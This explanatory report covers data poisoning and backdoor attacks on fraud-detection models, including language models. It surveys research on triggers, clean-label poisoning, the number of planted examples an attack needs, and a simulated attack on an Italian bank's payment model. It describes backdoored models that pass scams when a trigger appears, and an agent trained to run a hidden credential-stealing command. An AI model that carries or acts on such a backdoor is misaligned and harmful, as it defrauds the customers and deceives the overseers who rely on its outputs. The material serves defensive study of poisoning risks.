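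When some fraud is already mislabelled as legitimate, a poisoner needs to plant fewer messages. If the bank had already stored 8 of the 20 deposit scams as legitimate, 5 planted messages would be enough to take p below 0.5, instead of 21. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) reports that hidden fraud is spread unevenly, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the case and those connected to it. Some types of fraud will therefore start much closer to the 0.5 boundary than others.

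### The cost of false alarms and missed fraud

A missed fraud usually costs far more than an unnecessary review. According to Computer Weekly, British victims lost £576 million last year to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. There were more than 280,000 cases, with an average loss of about £2,000. Firms bear most of the loss in cases covered by Britain's reimbursement rules, and repaid 88% of it between October 2024 and March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

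*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) summarises the trade-off as λ, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud. If a review always stops a real fraud, it is worth doing when the probability of fraud exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Suppose a missed fraud costs the firms involved £1,800 and a false alarm costs £20 in staff time and inconvenience. A review is then worth doing when the probability of fraud exceeds about 1.1%, or one real fraud in about 90 alerts.

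That calculation assumes that someone has time for every review. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. With a full team and a fixed alert threshold, victims lost 12% of the money at stake. With half the team, 77% of alerts expired before anyone looked at them, and losses rose to 32%. A poisoning attack that doubled the number of alerts would put a full team under similar pressure.

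A less accurate score can increase both false alarms and missed fraud. In another set of simulations, Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to the fraud score and measured its quality by the chance that it ranked a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one. When that chance fell from 94% to 82%, losses under the same rule rose from 12% to 57%, and legitimate payments blocked rose from about 400 to nearly 2,000. At 70%, the system blocked 423,000 legitimate payments. At an assumed cost of 50 reais plus 2% of the payment's value per blocked payment, the total damage was almost eight times the money the fraudsters were trying to steal.

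False alarms also cost more when the bank refuses a payment instead of sending it for review. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) cites an industry estimate of $118 billion in wrongly blocked card sales, compared with $9 billion in actual card fraud. The figures are not directly comparable, because a shop loses only its profit on a blocked sale, and the customer may pay another way.

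Staff are likely to notice a flood of false alarms within days, but missed fraud can take much longer to appear. Frontier Economics (2026), in an evaluation for the British regulator, cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. A bank that retrains its tool every few months could do so several times before those reports arrive.

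## How does a backdoor get into a language-model detector?

The mislabelled deposit messages in the earlier example would make a tool miss every deposit scam, including those run by fraudsters who had no part in the attack. A backdoor is usually more selective. The tool still catches deposit scams unless the message contains the trigger, which is the word, name, phrase or pattern that activates the backdoor.

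A backdoor is measured by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, and by the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, a short phrase came before the question and the recorded answer agreed with the user's mistake. The trained models accepted nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase was present, but still answered about 88% of questions correctly without it. Tests on ordinary questions would therefore not reveal the backdoor, and a tester would have to guess the phrase to find it.

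### Why training creates the exception

Suppose a fraudster sends scam messages that all mention the same made-up company and contain normal scam wording, such as a request to move money to a safe account. The bank stores these messages as "legitimate". Training can reduce the loss on them in two ways. It can make the scam wording count for less, but that would raise the loss on the bank's real fraud cases, which contain the same wording with the label "fraud". Or it can make the company name a strong sign of legitimacy, which wouldn't raise the loss on other examples because none of them mention the company.

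Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, worked through the mathematics for a simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each phrase and converts the total into a probability. If a positive total points to fraud, the push on the trigger's weight from one training example is proportional to

x × (y − p)

where x is the number of times the trigger appears in the message and y − p is, as before, the gap between the recorded label and the model's probability of fraud. When a message does not contain the trigger, x is zero and the push is zero. A bank could therefore add thousands of correctly labelled cases without directly correcting the trigger's weight.

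Suppose the weights of the words in a typical scam add up to +3, which gives a fraud probability of 0.95. The company name starts with a weight of 0, and each planted scam lowers that weight. Once it reaches −6, a scam that mentions the company totals −3 and has a fraud probability of 0.05. The same scam without the name still has a fraud probability of 0.95.

A language model has no single weight for a phrase, so the formula is only a guide. But Wan and colleagues used it to choose their planted examples, which worked on language models with up to 11 billion parameters.

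*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models in which a trigger switches the output to another language, such as French or German. The models recognised the trigger early in their processing and handled it with many of the same components as ordinary text in that language. If fraud detectors work similarly, a trigger would only need to connect to the components the model already uses to recognise legitimate messages. That connection may be hard to remove. When Khilar restored all the weights in which the trigger had left a readable trace, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

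The same kind of shortcut can form without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" in models of computer code. The models learned to rely on certain words because clean but biased training data linked those words to one answer.

### What can serve as a trigger

Many early attacks on text models used rare words or meaningless strings of letters, which a model can easily pick out but a reader may notice. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, instead used a whole sentence to attack an older type of neural network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted a remark about having watched the film into negative reviews and changed the labels to "positive". Poisoning 1% of the training set, or about 100 of 10,000 reviews, gave an attack success rate of around 95%, and accuracy on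 ordinary reviews stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. A stock courtesy in an email to a bank would be just as easy to overlook as the remark about the film.

A name can also be the trigger. Wan and colleagues used a famous film character's name and trained models on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting abusive comments. They poisoned the data for five of those tasks, then tested the models on thirteen tasks not used in training. The models misclassified nearly all the negative texts that mentioned the name, while ordinary accuracy did not change. If a bank trains one model to do several jobs, poisoned data for one job could therefore affect the others.

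Masking offers some protection against backdoors. The bank in Dana's case masks names and account numbers before training. If it also masks them in incoming messages, a customer's name cannot act as a trigger, because the model never receives it. A phrase or company name that the masking misses could still act as one.

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger instead of fixed words. They rewrote sentences to open with a subordinate clause, as in "When the payment arrives, please call me" rather than "Please call me when the payment arrives". They chose this pattern from twenty common ones because it was the rarest in the training data, so few ordinary examples would contradict it. The attack's success rates exceeded 90% on film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. However, they poisoned 20 to 30% of the training data, far more than an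 outside fraudster could plausibly supply. They named fraud detection as a vulnerable use but did not test it.

Words, phrases and grammatical forms are still the standard triggers for testing. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) uses one of each and plants it in 10% of the examples outside the class that the attacker wants the model to choose.

A trigger can also be a topic. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attack that pairs varied requests on one topic with answers written as if the user had added an extra instruction. The training data never stated the instruction, but the models learned to follow it whenever the topic came up. The mislabelled deposit scams come close to this, with deposits as the topic. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026),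 Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that a trigger is now better understood as a type of condition than as a particular string of text. A bank that searches its training data only for odd words would miss many of these conditions.

### Poisoning a whole task

Some attacks have no trigger in the input. The model misbehaves whenever it performs a certain task, such as summarising, and behaves normally on other tasks.

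In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned answer included content chosen by the attacker, such as a country or a year. With the attack settings that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models included this content in more than 70% of their answers on the poisoned task. The average across all settings was 38.8%. On other tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of answers, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

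Most of these tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights. Average success was only 4.7% when training adjusted all of a model's weights, but full training does not always prevent the attack. In a follow-up, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), 16 of 72 models poisoned with full training produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. All 16 were trained at the higher of the learning rates tested, so each training step changed their weights by more.

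The follow-up also found that the damage was less confined to the intended task. Of 108 models poisoned through LoRA, 53 reached 60% on that task, and 23 also reached 60% on another. A scanner built to reconstruct triggers flagged none of the 18 poisoned models it checked, because they had no trigger.

Both studies tested open-ended writing, so they are most relevant to a fraud tool that drafts summaries. A poisoned tool might routinely include a reassuring phrase in its summaries of a certain kind of case. But the attacker would have to plant summaries in the training data, and investigators write those, not customers, so an insider, a purchased dataset or a downloaded model would be a more likely route than customer chats. For a tool that only answers "fraud" or "legitimate", every message belongs to the same task, so poisoning the whole task would lower the tool's overall accuracy.

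### Wrong labels and correct labels

The attacks on classifiers described so far in this section all attach a wrong label to the planted text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the desired class and leaves their labels unchanged. For a fraud tool, these would be genuine messages about genuine payments, with the trigger added.

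The model learns the trigger much more slowly from correctly labeled examples. In the simple classifier, suppose the wording of a genuine message adds up to −3, which gives a fraud probability of 0.05. This prediction is already close to the label "legitimate", so the small remaining error changes the trigger's weight only slightly. The table compares how strongly each kind of planted example pushes that weight down when the trigger appears once.

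| Trigger's weight so far | Push from a scam labelled "legitimate" | Push from a genuine message labelled "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| −6 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The scam pushes about 20 times as hard at the start and about 200 times as hard once the weight reaches −3, where the model becomes undecided about a typical scam with the trigger.

The gap is smaller in experiments but still large. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) estimated that clean-label attacks typically need eight to ten times as many planted examples as attacks that use wrong labels. To backdoor a BERT model that classified film reviews, they needed fewer than 300 wrongly labelled examples or nearly 3,000 correctly labelled ones. On a spam filter trained on Enron emails, the clean-label attack took more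 than 10,000 examples. Adding that many "not spam" emails cut the filter's accuracy from 99.4% to 52.5%, a drop any owner would notice.

They then cut the number of planted examples needed to as little as a fifth by changing a few words in each one, so that a model would misclassify it although its true label stayed the same. This makes y − p in the formula large again without a wrong label. The spam filter kept an accuracy of 99.3%.

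Later work got a similar benefit without disguising the text. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, trained a stand-in model and put the trigger into the correctly labelled examples that were hardest for it to classify. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on average, compared with 42% when the examples were chosen at random. These averages cover 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, and individual results ranged from 0 to 100%. On one hate-speech detector, changing only how the examples were chosen raised a sentence trigger's success rate from 0 to 100%.

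Some of the failed attacks are weak evidence of resistance to poisoning. In one run with random selection, the attack success rate was zero, but the model's accuracy on ordinary film reviews was 49.9%, so it had not learned the task. The method requires access to the training data, which an outside fraudster would not normally have.

A bank's records could make both kinds of attack easier than they were in these experiments. Unreported scams stored as "legitimate" already supply wrongly labelled examples, and genuine payments that look suspicious supply correctly labelled ones that are hard to classify. When an investigator clears one of these payments, the example affects the model far more than a routine message does. Cleared false alarms therefore deserve attention out of proportion to their number, especially if several share an unusual feature.

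### The closest experiment to a bank's fraud tool

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) poisoned language models that sort computer-security alerts. As in fraud work, a small team receives more alerts than it can investigate and uses a model to decide which ones to ignore. In their scenario, the team downloads a fine-tuned model because it scores better than the team's current model.

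The researchers generated 1,000 alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a short text and a label. They also generated 200 malicious alerts from a single user, all labelled "benign". They kept 100 of these for testing and added the other 100 to the original alerts. This gave a poisoned dataset of 1,100 alerts, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and restricted the output during training to the two labels.

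| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: target user's malicious alerts passed as benign | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: target user's malicious alerts passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret the last row as showing a perfect backdoor in models that otherwise work well. They note that the poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as the untrained ones, so a team with little time might gladly switch to them. They acknowledge that their alerts were artificial and much simpler than real ones.

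### Was it a backdoor?

A simpler possible explanation for the figures is that the poisoned models answered "benign" to everything. Since 85% of the original alerts were benign, such a model would score about 85% without detecting anything. It would also pass every malicious alert, whether from the target user or anyone else.

Qwen's result before training supports this explanation. The model called none of the target user's malicious alerts benign, and its accuracy of 17.3% is close to the share of malicious alerts in the data, so it may have answered "malicious" every time. If it did, a model that always answered "benign" would score the remaining 82.7% on the same test. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, although they differ in size and design and had scored ten points apart after clean training.

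The test set may also have been contaminated. An accuracy of 82.7% is impossible on 100 alerts, a tenth of the original data, but it matches 91 correct answers out of 110, a tenth of the poisoned data. If the test alerts came from the poisoned data, some had the planted wrong labels, and the accuracy figure counts some of the attack's successes as correct answers.

A narrow backdoor should have left Llama's accuracy near 96%. The table compares the results expected under each explanation, assuming the cleanly trained Llama missed other users' malicious alerts about as often as the target user's.

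| | Accuracy | Target user's malicious alerts passed | Other users' malicious alerts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow backdoor in Llama | About 96% | 100% | About 20% |
| "Benign" every time | About 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Llama, as reported | 82.7% | 100% | Not reported |

Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report the most important results, which are recall for other users, a breakdown of the errors, and performance on the target user's benign alerts. Even with those results, Qwen would be a poor test. After clean training, it scored only one point higher than it would have by labelling every alert benign, and it missed most of the target user's malicious alerts, so it had little ability to detect threats that a backdoor could bypass.

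The planted labels could have damaged detection in general. Only 150 of the 250 malicious alerts in the combined data, or 60%, were labelled correctly. A model that ignored the users' names would have had much weaker evidence that suspicious programs were malicious, and most alerts in the dataset were already labelled "benign".

The experiment shows that about 100 wrong labels can badly damage a small detector, but not that the damage was limited to one user. Wan and colleagues provide better evidence that a name can act as a narrow trigger, because their models kept their ordinary accuracy. However, those models judged sentiment and abuse rather than security alerts.

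Two further tests would settle whether these models have a backdoor or are just broken detectors. The simpler one is to take a set of malicious alerts, change only the user's name, and run both versions through the poisoned model. A model with a backdoor would pass the alerts under the target user's name but flag them under other names, while a broken detector would pass both versions. The other test is to train a control model on the same 100 wrongly labelled alerts, but spread across many users. If the control model also passes all the target user's malicious alerts, concentrating the wrong labels on one person made no difference.

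## How many poisoned examples does it take?

Karlsen and Eilertsen damaged two security-alert detectors with 100 wrongly labelled alerts, about 9% of their data. At a bank with 200,000 labelled cases, an attacker might need only 100 planted messages if the number of poisoned examples matters, but about 18,000 if their share of the data matters. The larger number would be hard to plant through a chat window. Published experiments support both possibilities, partly because they tested different kinds of attack.

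### Evidence for a fixed number

Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make large datasets hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

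The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A bank is more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again a hundredfold increase in the training data made little difference.

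The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more. With 1,000 examples, poisoning GPT-3.5 took 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting and 90 at the lowest.

They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The k needed for a given success rate grows only as log log n. With the published constants, a training set 100 times larger requires about five more poisoned examples. The formula is a better guide to this trend than to the threshold, because it puts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, below the measured range.

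More complicated behaviour seems to need more examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a software agent to run a hidden command that steals the user's credentials from a certain year onwards. They did this 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even where they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attempts to plant agent behaviour earlier, while a model is learning from general text. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

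### Evidence for the share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make models generally favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, without a trigger. They told one model to favour the target and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed answers that referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models named the target far more often when asked about their favourites, and filtering the data rarely stopped the attack.

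One experiment mixed poisoned and clean examples to test whether the number of poisoned examples matters separately from their share of the data. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Poisoned examples made up 40% of both sets, so doubling their number without changing their share did not make the attack more effective.

This evidence is narrower than that of Souly and colleagues. It comes from one target and one model, and the larger training set is only twice the size of the smaller one, rather than 100 times. The content of the examples also had a large effect. The model named the target more than half of the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to more constrained prompts.

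### Why a rare trigger differs from a broad shift

Both results can be right if clean examples counteract one kind of attack and not the other. An attack that makes the model favor something in general changes its answers to ordinary prompts. Clean examples counteract this because they pair ordinary prompts with unbiased answers. But clean examples without the trigger don't teach the model how to respond when the trigger appears.

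The earlier formulas for simple classifiers are consistent with this. The fraud probability for a group of similar messages depends on the mix of labels in that group, and only examples that contain a trigger change the trigger's weight.

The useful figure for a fraud team is the share of messages containing the trigger that are wrongly labelled. Suppose an attacker plants 50 scams containing a trigger phrase, all labelled "legitimate". If the phrase also appears in 2,000 confirmed frauds, the planted messages are 2.4% of those containing it, and the model will probably still treat such messages as fraud. If the phrase appears nowhere else, they are 100%, however many other cases the bank has. Mislabelling deposit scams without a trigger is closer to trying to shift the model's behaviour broadly, because correctly labelled deposit scams counteract the wrong labels.

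The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger when they replaced the clean part of a mixture with weakly poisoned examples. That would happen if clean examples counteract the poison, but also if the weakly poisoned examples added to it. They also built a version of the attack with a trigger, but used only one mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. A proper test would run both kinds of attack on the same model and vary the number and share independently.

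The explanation also leaves out that later clean training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on general text, the backdoor faded slowly. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 further clean examples. In a language model, clean examples can still disturb the weights that the backdoor relies on. Examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour worked faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30%.

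An old backdoor may therefore weaken over time if a bank updates its existing tool using only new cases. If the bank instead starts again from the original model and trains on all its stored cases, the poisoned examples are mixed in with the rest and plant the backdoor again each time.

### Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. They told a model to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The answers contained only numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. A second copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered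 in German for 72% of prompts containing the name, and still answered in English when the prompt had another name. Extra training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model can link German to either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it links German mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature and is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation. They express this as

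L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

where L is how strongly the trigger brings out the planted behaviour, from 0 to 1, P is the number of poisoned examples and C is the number of clean ones. The value q is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 250 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.14, however much clean data there is. The experiments also showed a minimum number of poisoned examples, which for one model was about 500 among 100,000 clean ones.

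Most of a bank's training data has the same task and format as any planted message, so it could provide this contrast. The effect may still matter less for a classifier than the German result suggests. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network read as "7" from 9.8% to 60.5%. But the network almost always read patched digits from 0 to 4 as "7", with or without the clean images.

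The equivalent for a bank would be deposit scams that contain a trigger and are labeled "legitimate". In either case, training on these examples would probably make the model miss later deposit scams that contain the trigger. Whether the same trigger also makes it miss fake invoices might depend on the clean data.

Clean data can also keep a backdoor hidden. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

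### The same number can succeed or fail

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. In one attack, with nine poisoned and 900 clean examples, randomly chosen sets succeeded 20% of the time on average, while a carefully chosen set succeeded 80% of the time.

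The effect of a set of poisoned examples can't be predicted by adding up the effects of each one. In a smaller version of that attack, adding a fourth example to a set of three raised the success rate from 33% to 76%, but four copies of the best single example had a success rate of 0%. A bank that tests its tool by poisoning a few random examples could therefore badly underestimate the worst case. An outside fraudster would struggle to exploit this, because the search for effective sets used about 1,500 rounds of training and testing. A supplier or insider could run the search on a similar model, although the chosen sets gave only a modest advantage on other models.

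Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the clean data without changing the poisoned examples. The attack failed completely when each training step averaged over the whole dataset, but still succeeded up to 71% of the time in some runs with small batches. The difference may come from how much each poisoned example contributes to an update. When a step averages over a whole dataset of n examples, each poisoned example contributes 1/n of the update, so doubling the data roughly halves its influence. When a step averages over a batch of 32, a poisoned example contributes 1/32 of the update for any batch that includes it, however large the dataset is. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, which may be one reason the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data.

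Attack success also depends on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples with different random seeds, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The kind of text also affects success. Kirci and Gursoy used correctly labelled examples with a writing style as the trigger. They reached almost 100% success on film reviews with 1 to 2% of the data poisoned, but only about 60% on hate speech with 10% poisoned.

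Larger models tend to learn from fewer poisoned examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. Larger models learned significantly more harmful behaviour and political bias. They also tended to learn more of a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code, but that result was not statistically significant. The Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend overall. If a bank moves its fraud tool to a larger model, the new model may tolerate fewer poisoned examples than the old one did.

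### What 250 examples would mean for a fraud team

In a dataset of 200,000 labelled cases, 250 poisoned examples make up only 0.125% of the total, but if only 2,000 of the cases are fraud, they equal an eighth of the number of fraud cases. Someone with ten accounts could produce that many by writing 25 messages from each over a few months. Getting them all labelled "legitimate" would be harder, especially if they contained scams.

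The experiment closest to poisoning a fraud-detection model used far fewer than 250 poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 546 examples to sort prompts into malicious and harmless, then added malicious prompts that contained a trigger and were labeled "harmless". Ten planted examples had no effect. With 25, the model labeled every malicious test prompt that contained the trigger as harmless, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 96%. A larger model needed about 15. With a different trigger phrase, 25 examples worked 79% of the time on average.

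Lelle did not vary the amount of clean data, so the experiment cannot show whether a bank's risk depends on the number of poisoned examples (25) or their share of the data (4%). The table shows how much the choice between these two measures matters across the experiments.

| What the model learned | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Same share of 200,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| To produce gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of the text | Fewer than 1 to 7 |
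| To answer in German after a trigger (GPT-3.5) | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | 100 to 18,000 |
| To pass malicious prompts with a trigger | 25 | About 4% | About 8,800 |
| To run a hidden command after a certain date | About 1,000 | About 24% to 56% | 48,000 to 111,000 |
| To favour a target, with no trigger | 2,000 | 40% | 80,000 |

Neither column of results gives a fixed number that a bank could use as a safety limit. The figure of 250 is especially unsuitable because it comes from models that learned to produce gibberish while training on general text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, far longer than most chat messages. The models also trained on each document only once, whereas fine-tuning usually repeats its examples. Some of these differences could raise the number of poisoned examples needed, while others could lower it.

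It is also harder to plant a trigger that hides scams from a fraud model than one that makes a model produce gibberish. Ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts a rule to produce gibberish after a rare string. A trigger that hides a scam has to outweigh the scam's wording, and training on the bank's real fraud cases keeps reinforcing the link between that wording and fraud.

The researchers also controlled the poisoned examples completely, including the labels or answers, which a bank's customers usually can't do. Multiplying Lelle's 25 by Gupta and Krishna's factor of eight to ten for correctly labelled examples gives 200 to 250. This is only a rough guess, because the two results come from unrelated systems, and its resemblance to the better-known figure is a coincidence.

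Many planted messages would never reach the training data either. Suppose a bank keeps one in 20 legitimate messages, to balance them against the rarer frauds, and uses 75% of the selected cases for training. A customer would have to send about 6,700 messages to get 250 into the training set. An insider or data supplier who can edit the finished set avoids that loss and can also choose the labels, so the lower figures of 25 to 90 are more relevant to them.

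## What happened when researchers poisoned models of bank transactions?

If a bank's model misses a fraud and nobody reports it, the payment can end up in the training data labelled "legitimate". In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) built an attack that exploits this feedback loop and ran it on payments from an Italian bank. Their study is the most detailed on poisoning in fraud detection, although the models used payment records rather than messages.

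### How a missed fraud becomes a training example

The simulated attacker has infected customers' devices with malware. The attacker can watch customers' payments and send new ones from their accounts, but cannot edit the bank's records or labels.

Before sending a fraudulent payment, the attacker scores it with an imitation of the bank's model and lowers the amount until the imitation classifies it as legitimate. If the bank's model then flags the payment, the bank protects the account and the attack on that customer ends. If the bank's model doesn't flag it, the payment enters the training data as legitimate. The attacker waits for the bank to retrain, then tries to steal more.

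Evasion and poisoning are therefore the same act here, as Biarese (2023) notes in *AdvBench*, a thesis from the same university. For models trained with the loss described earlier, the frauds that barely get through do the most damage. A fraud scored at 0.45 pushes down the scores of similar payments nine times as hard as one scored at 0.05.

Paladini and colleagues used two datasets from the same bank. They trained the attacker's imitation model on about 588,000 payments from 2012 and 2013, and the bank's models on about 476,000 from 2014 and 2015. The legitimate payments were real. Frauds made up about 1% of each dataset and were nearly all artificial, though the later dataset included some real cases.

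The researchers attacked six types of model over two simulated months, with the bank retraining every week or every two weeks. The attacker had full, partial or no knowledge of the bank's system, and followed a cautious, medium or greedy plan. Each attack had thirty victims, and the results are averages of three runs.

### How much the attacker stole

With full knowledge, the attacker could test every payment on an exact copy of the bank's model. The bank never detected these attacks, and the most successful one took €1,029,231.

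When the attackers had partial or no knowledge of the bank's model, the bank detected fraud against 53 to 91% of the victims, but often too late. The total stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. Partial knowledge, which meant knowing the model's inputs and its retraining schedule, gave the attackers no consistent advantage over having no knowledge.

The attacks planted few examples. In the limited-knowledge attacks, missed frauds made up 0.011 to 0.024% of the bank's payments, or about 55 to 114 payments.

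The table shows the average amount stolen across the three plans when the bank retrained every two weeks. The defence, explained below, adds artificial frauds to the training data. Random forests and XGBoost each combine many decision trees. The active-learning model combines a random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns what ordinary payments look like.

| Model | Legitimate payments flagged before the defence | No knowledge: stolen without defence | No knowledge: with defence | Full knowledge: stolen without defence | Full knowledge: with defence |
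|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

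Across all six models without the defence, the more legitimate payments a model flagged, the less it lost to an attacker with no knowledge. The random forest and the active-learning model may therefore have seemed resistant partly because they flagged more payments. All six models were designed to flag payments readily, and at most 21% of each model's alerts were correct.

The sums stolen in the simulation are probably higher than a real attacker could expect. The simulation protects a victim only when the model detects a fraud, so customers never report missing money to the bank. The data also contain no account balances to limit the thefts. The attacker needs a large set of real bank payments to train the imitation model, which Paladini and colleagues acknowledge is hard to get, and in this case the payments came from the bank under attack.

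An attack's success depends heavily on the quality of the imitation model. Biarese compared attacks that use only the imitation's outputs with attacks that also use its gradients, which show how to change a payment to lower its score. The gradient attacks stole far less unless the attacker had full knowledge, probably because they relied on a less accurate imitation. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a study of evasion in card fraud, also questions whether attacks that need a lot of inside information can scale.

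### Did the retraining help the attacker?

In the limited-knowledge attacks, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21 to 128% a week. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to the poisoned model becoming more tolerant, but they cannot confirm that because they ran no comparison in which the missed frauds stayed out of the training data. The attacker planned to take more in each round anyway, and an unpoisoned model might have let many of the larger payments through.

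Another possible explanation is that missed frauds changed the customers' own histories. The models compared each payment with the customer's earlier ones, using figures such as the total sent in the previous 14 days. Once a missed fraud is part of that history, the next large payment looks less unusual, even if the model itself has not changed.

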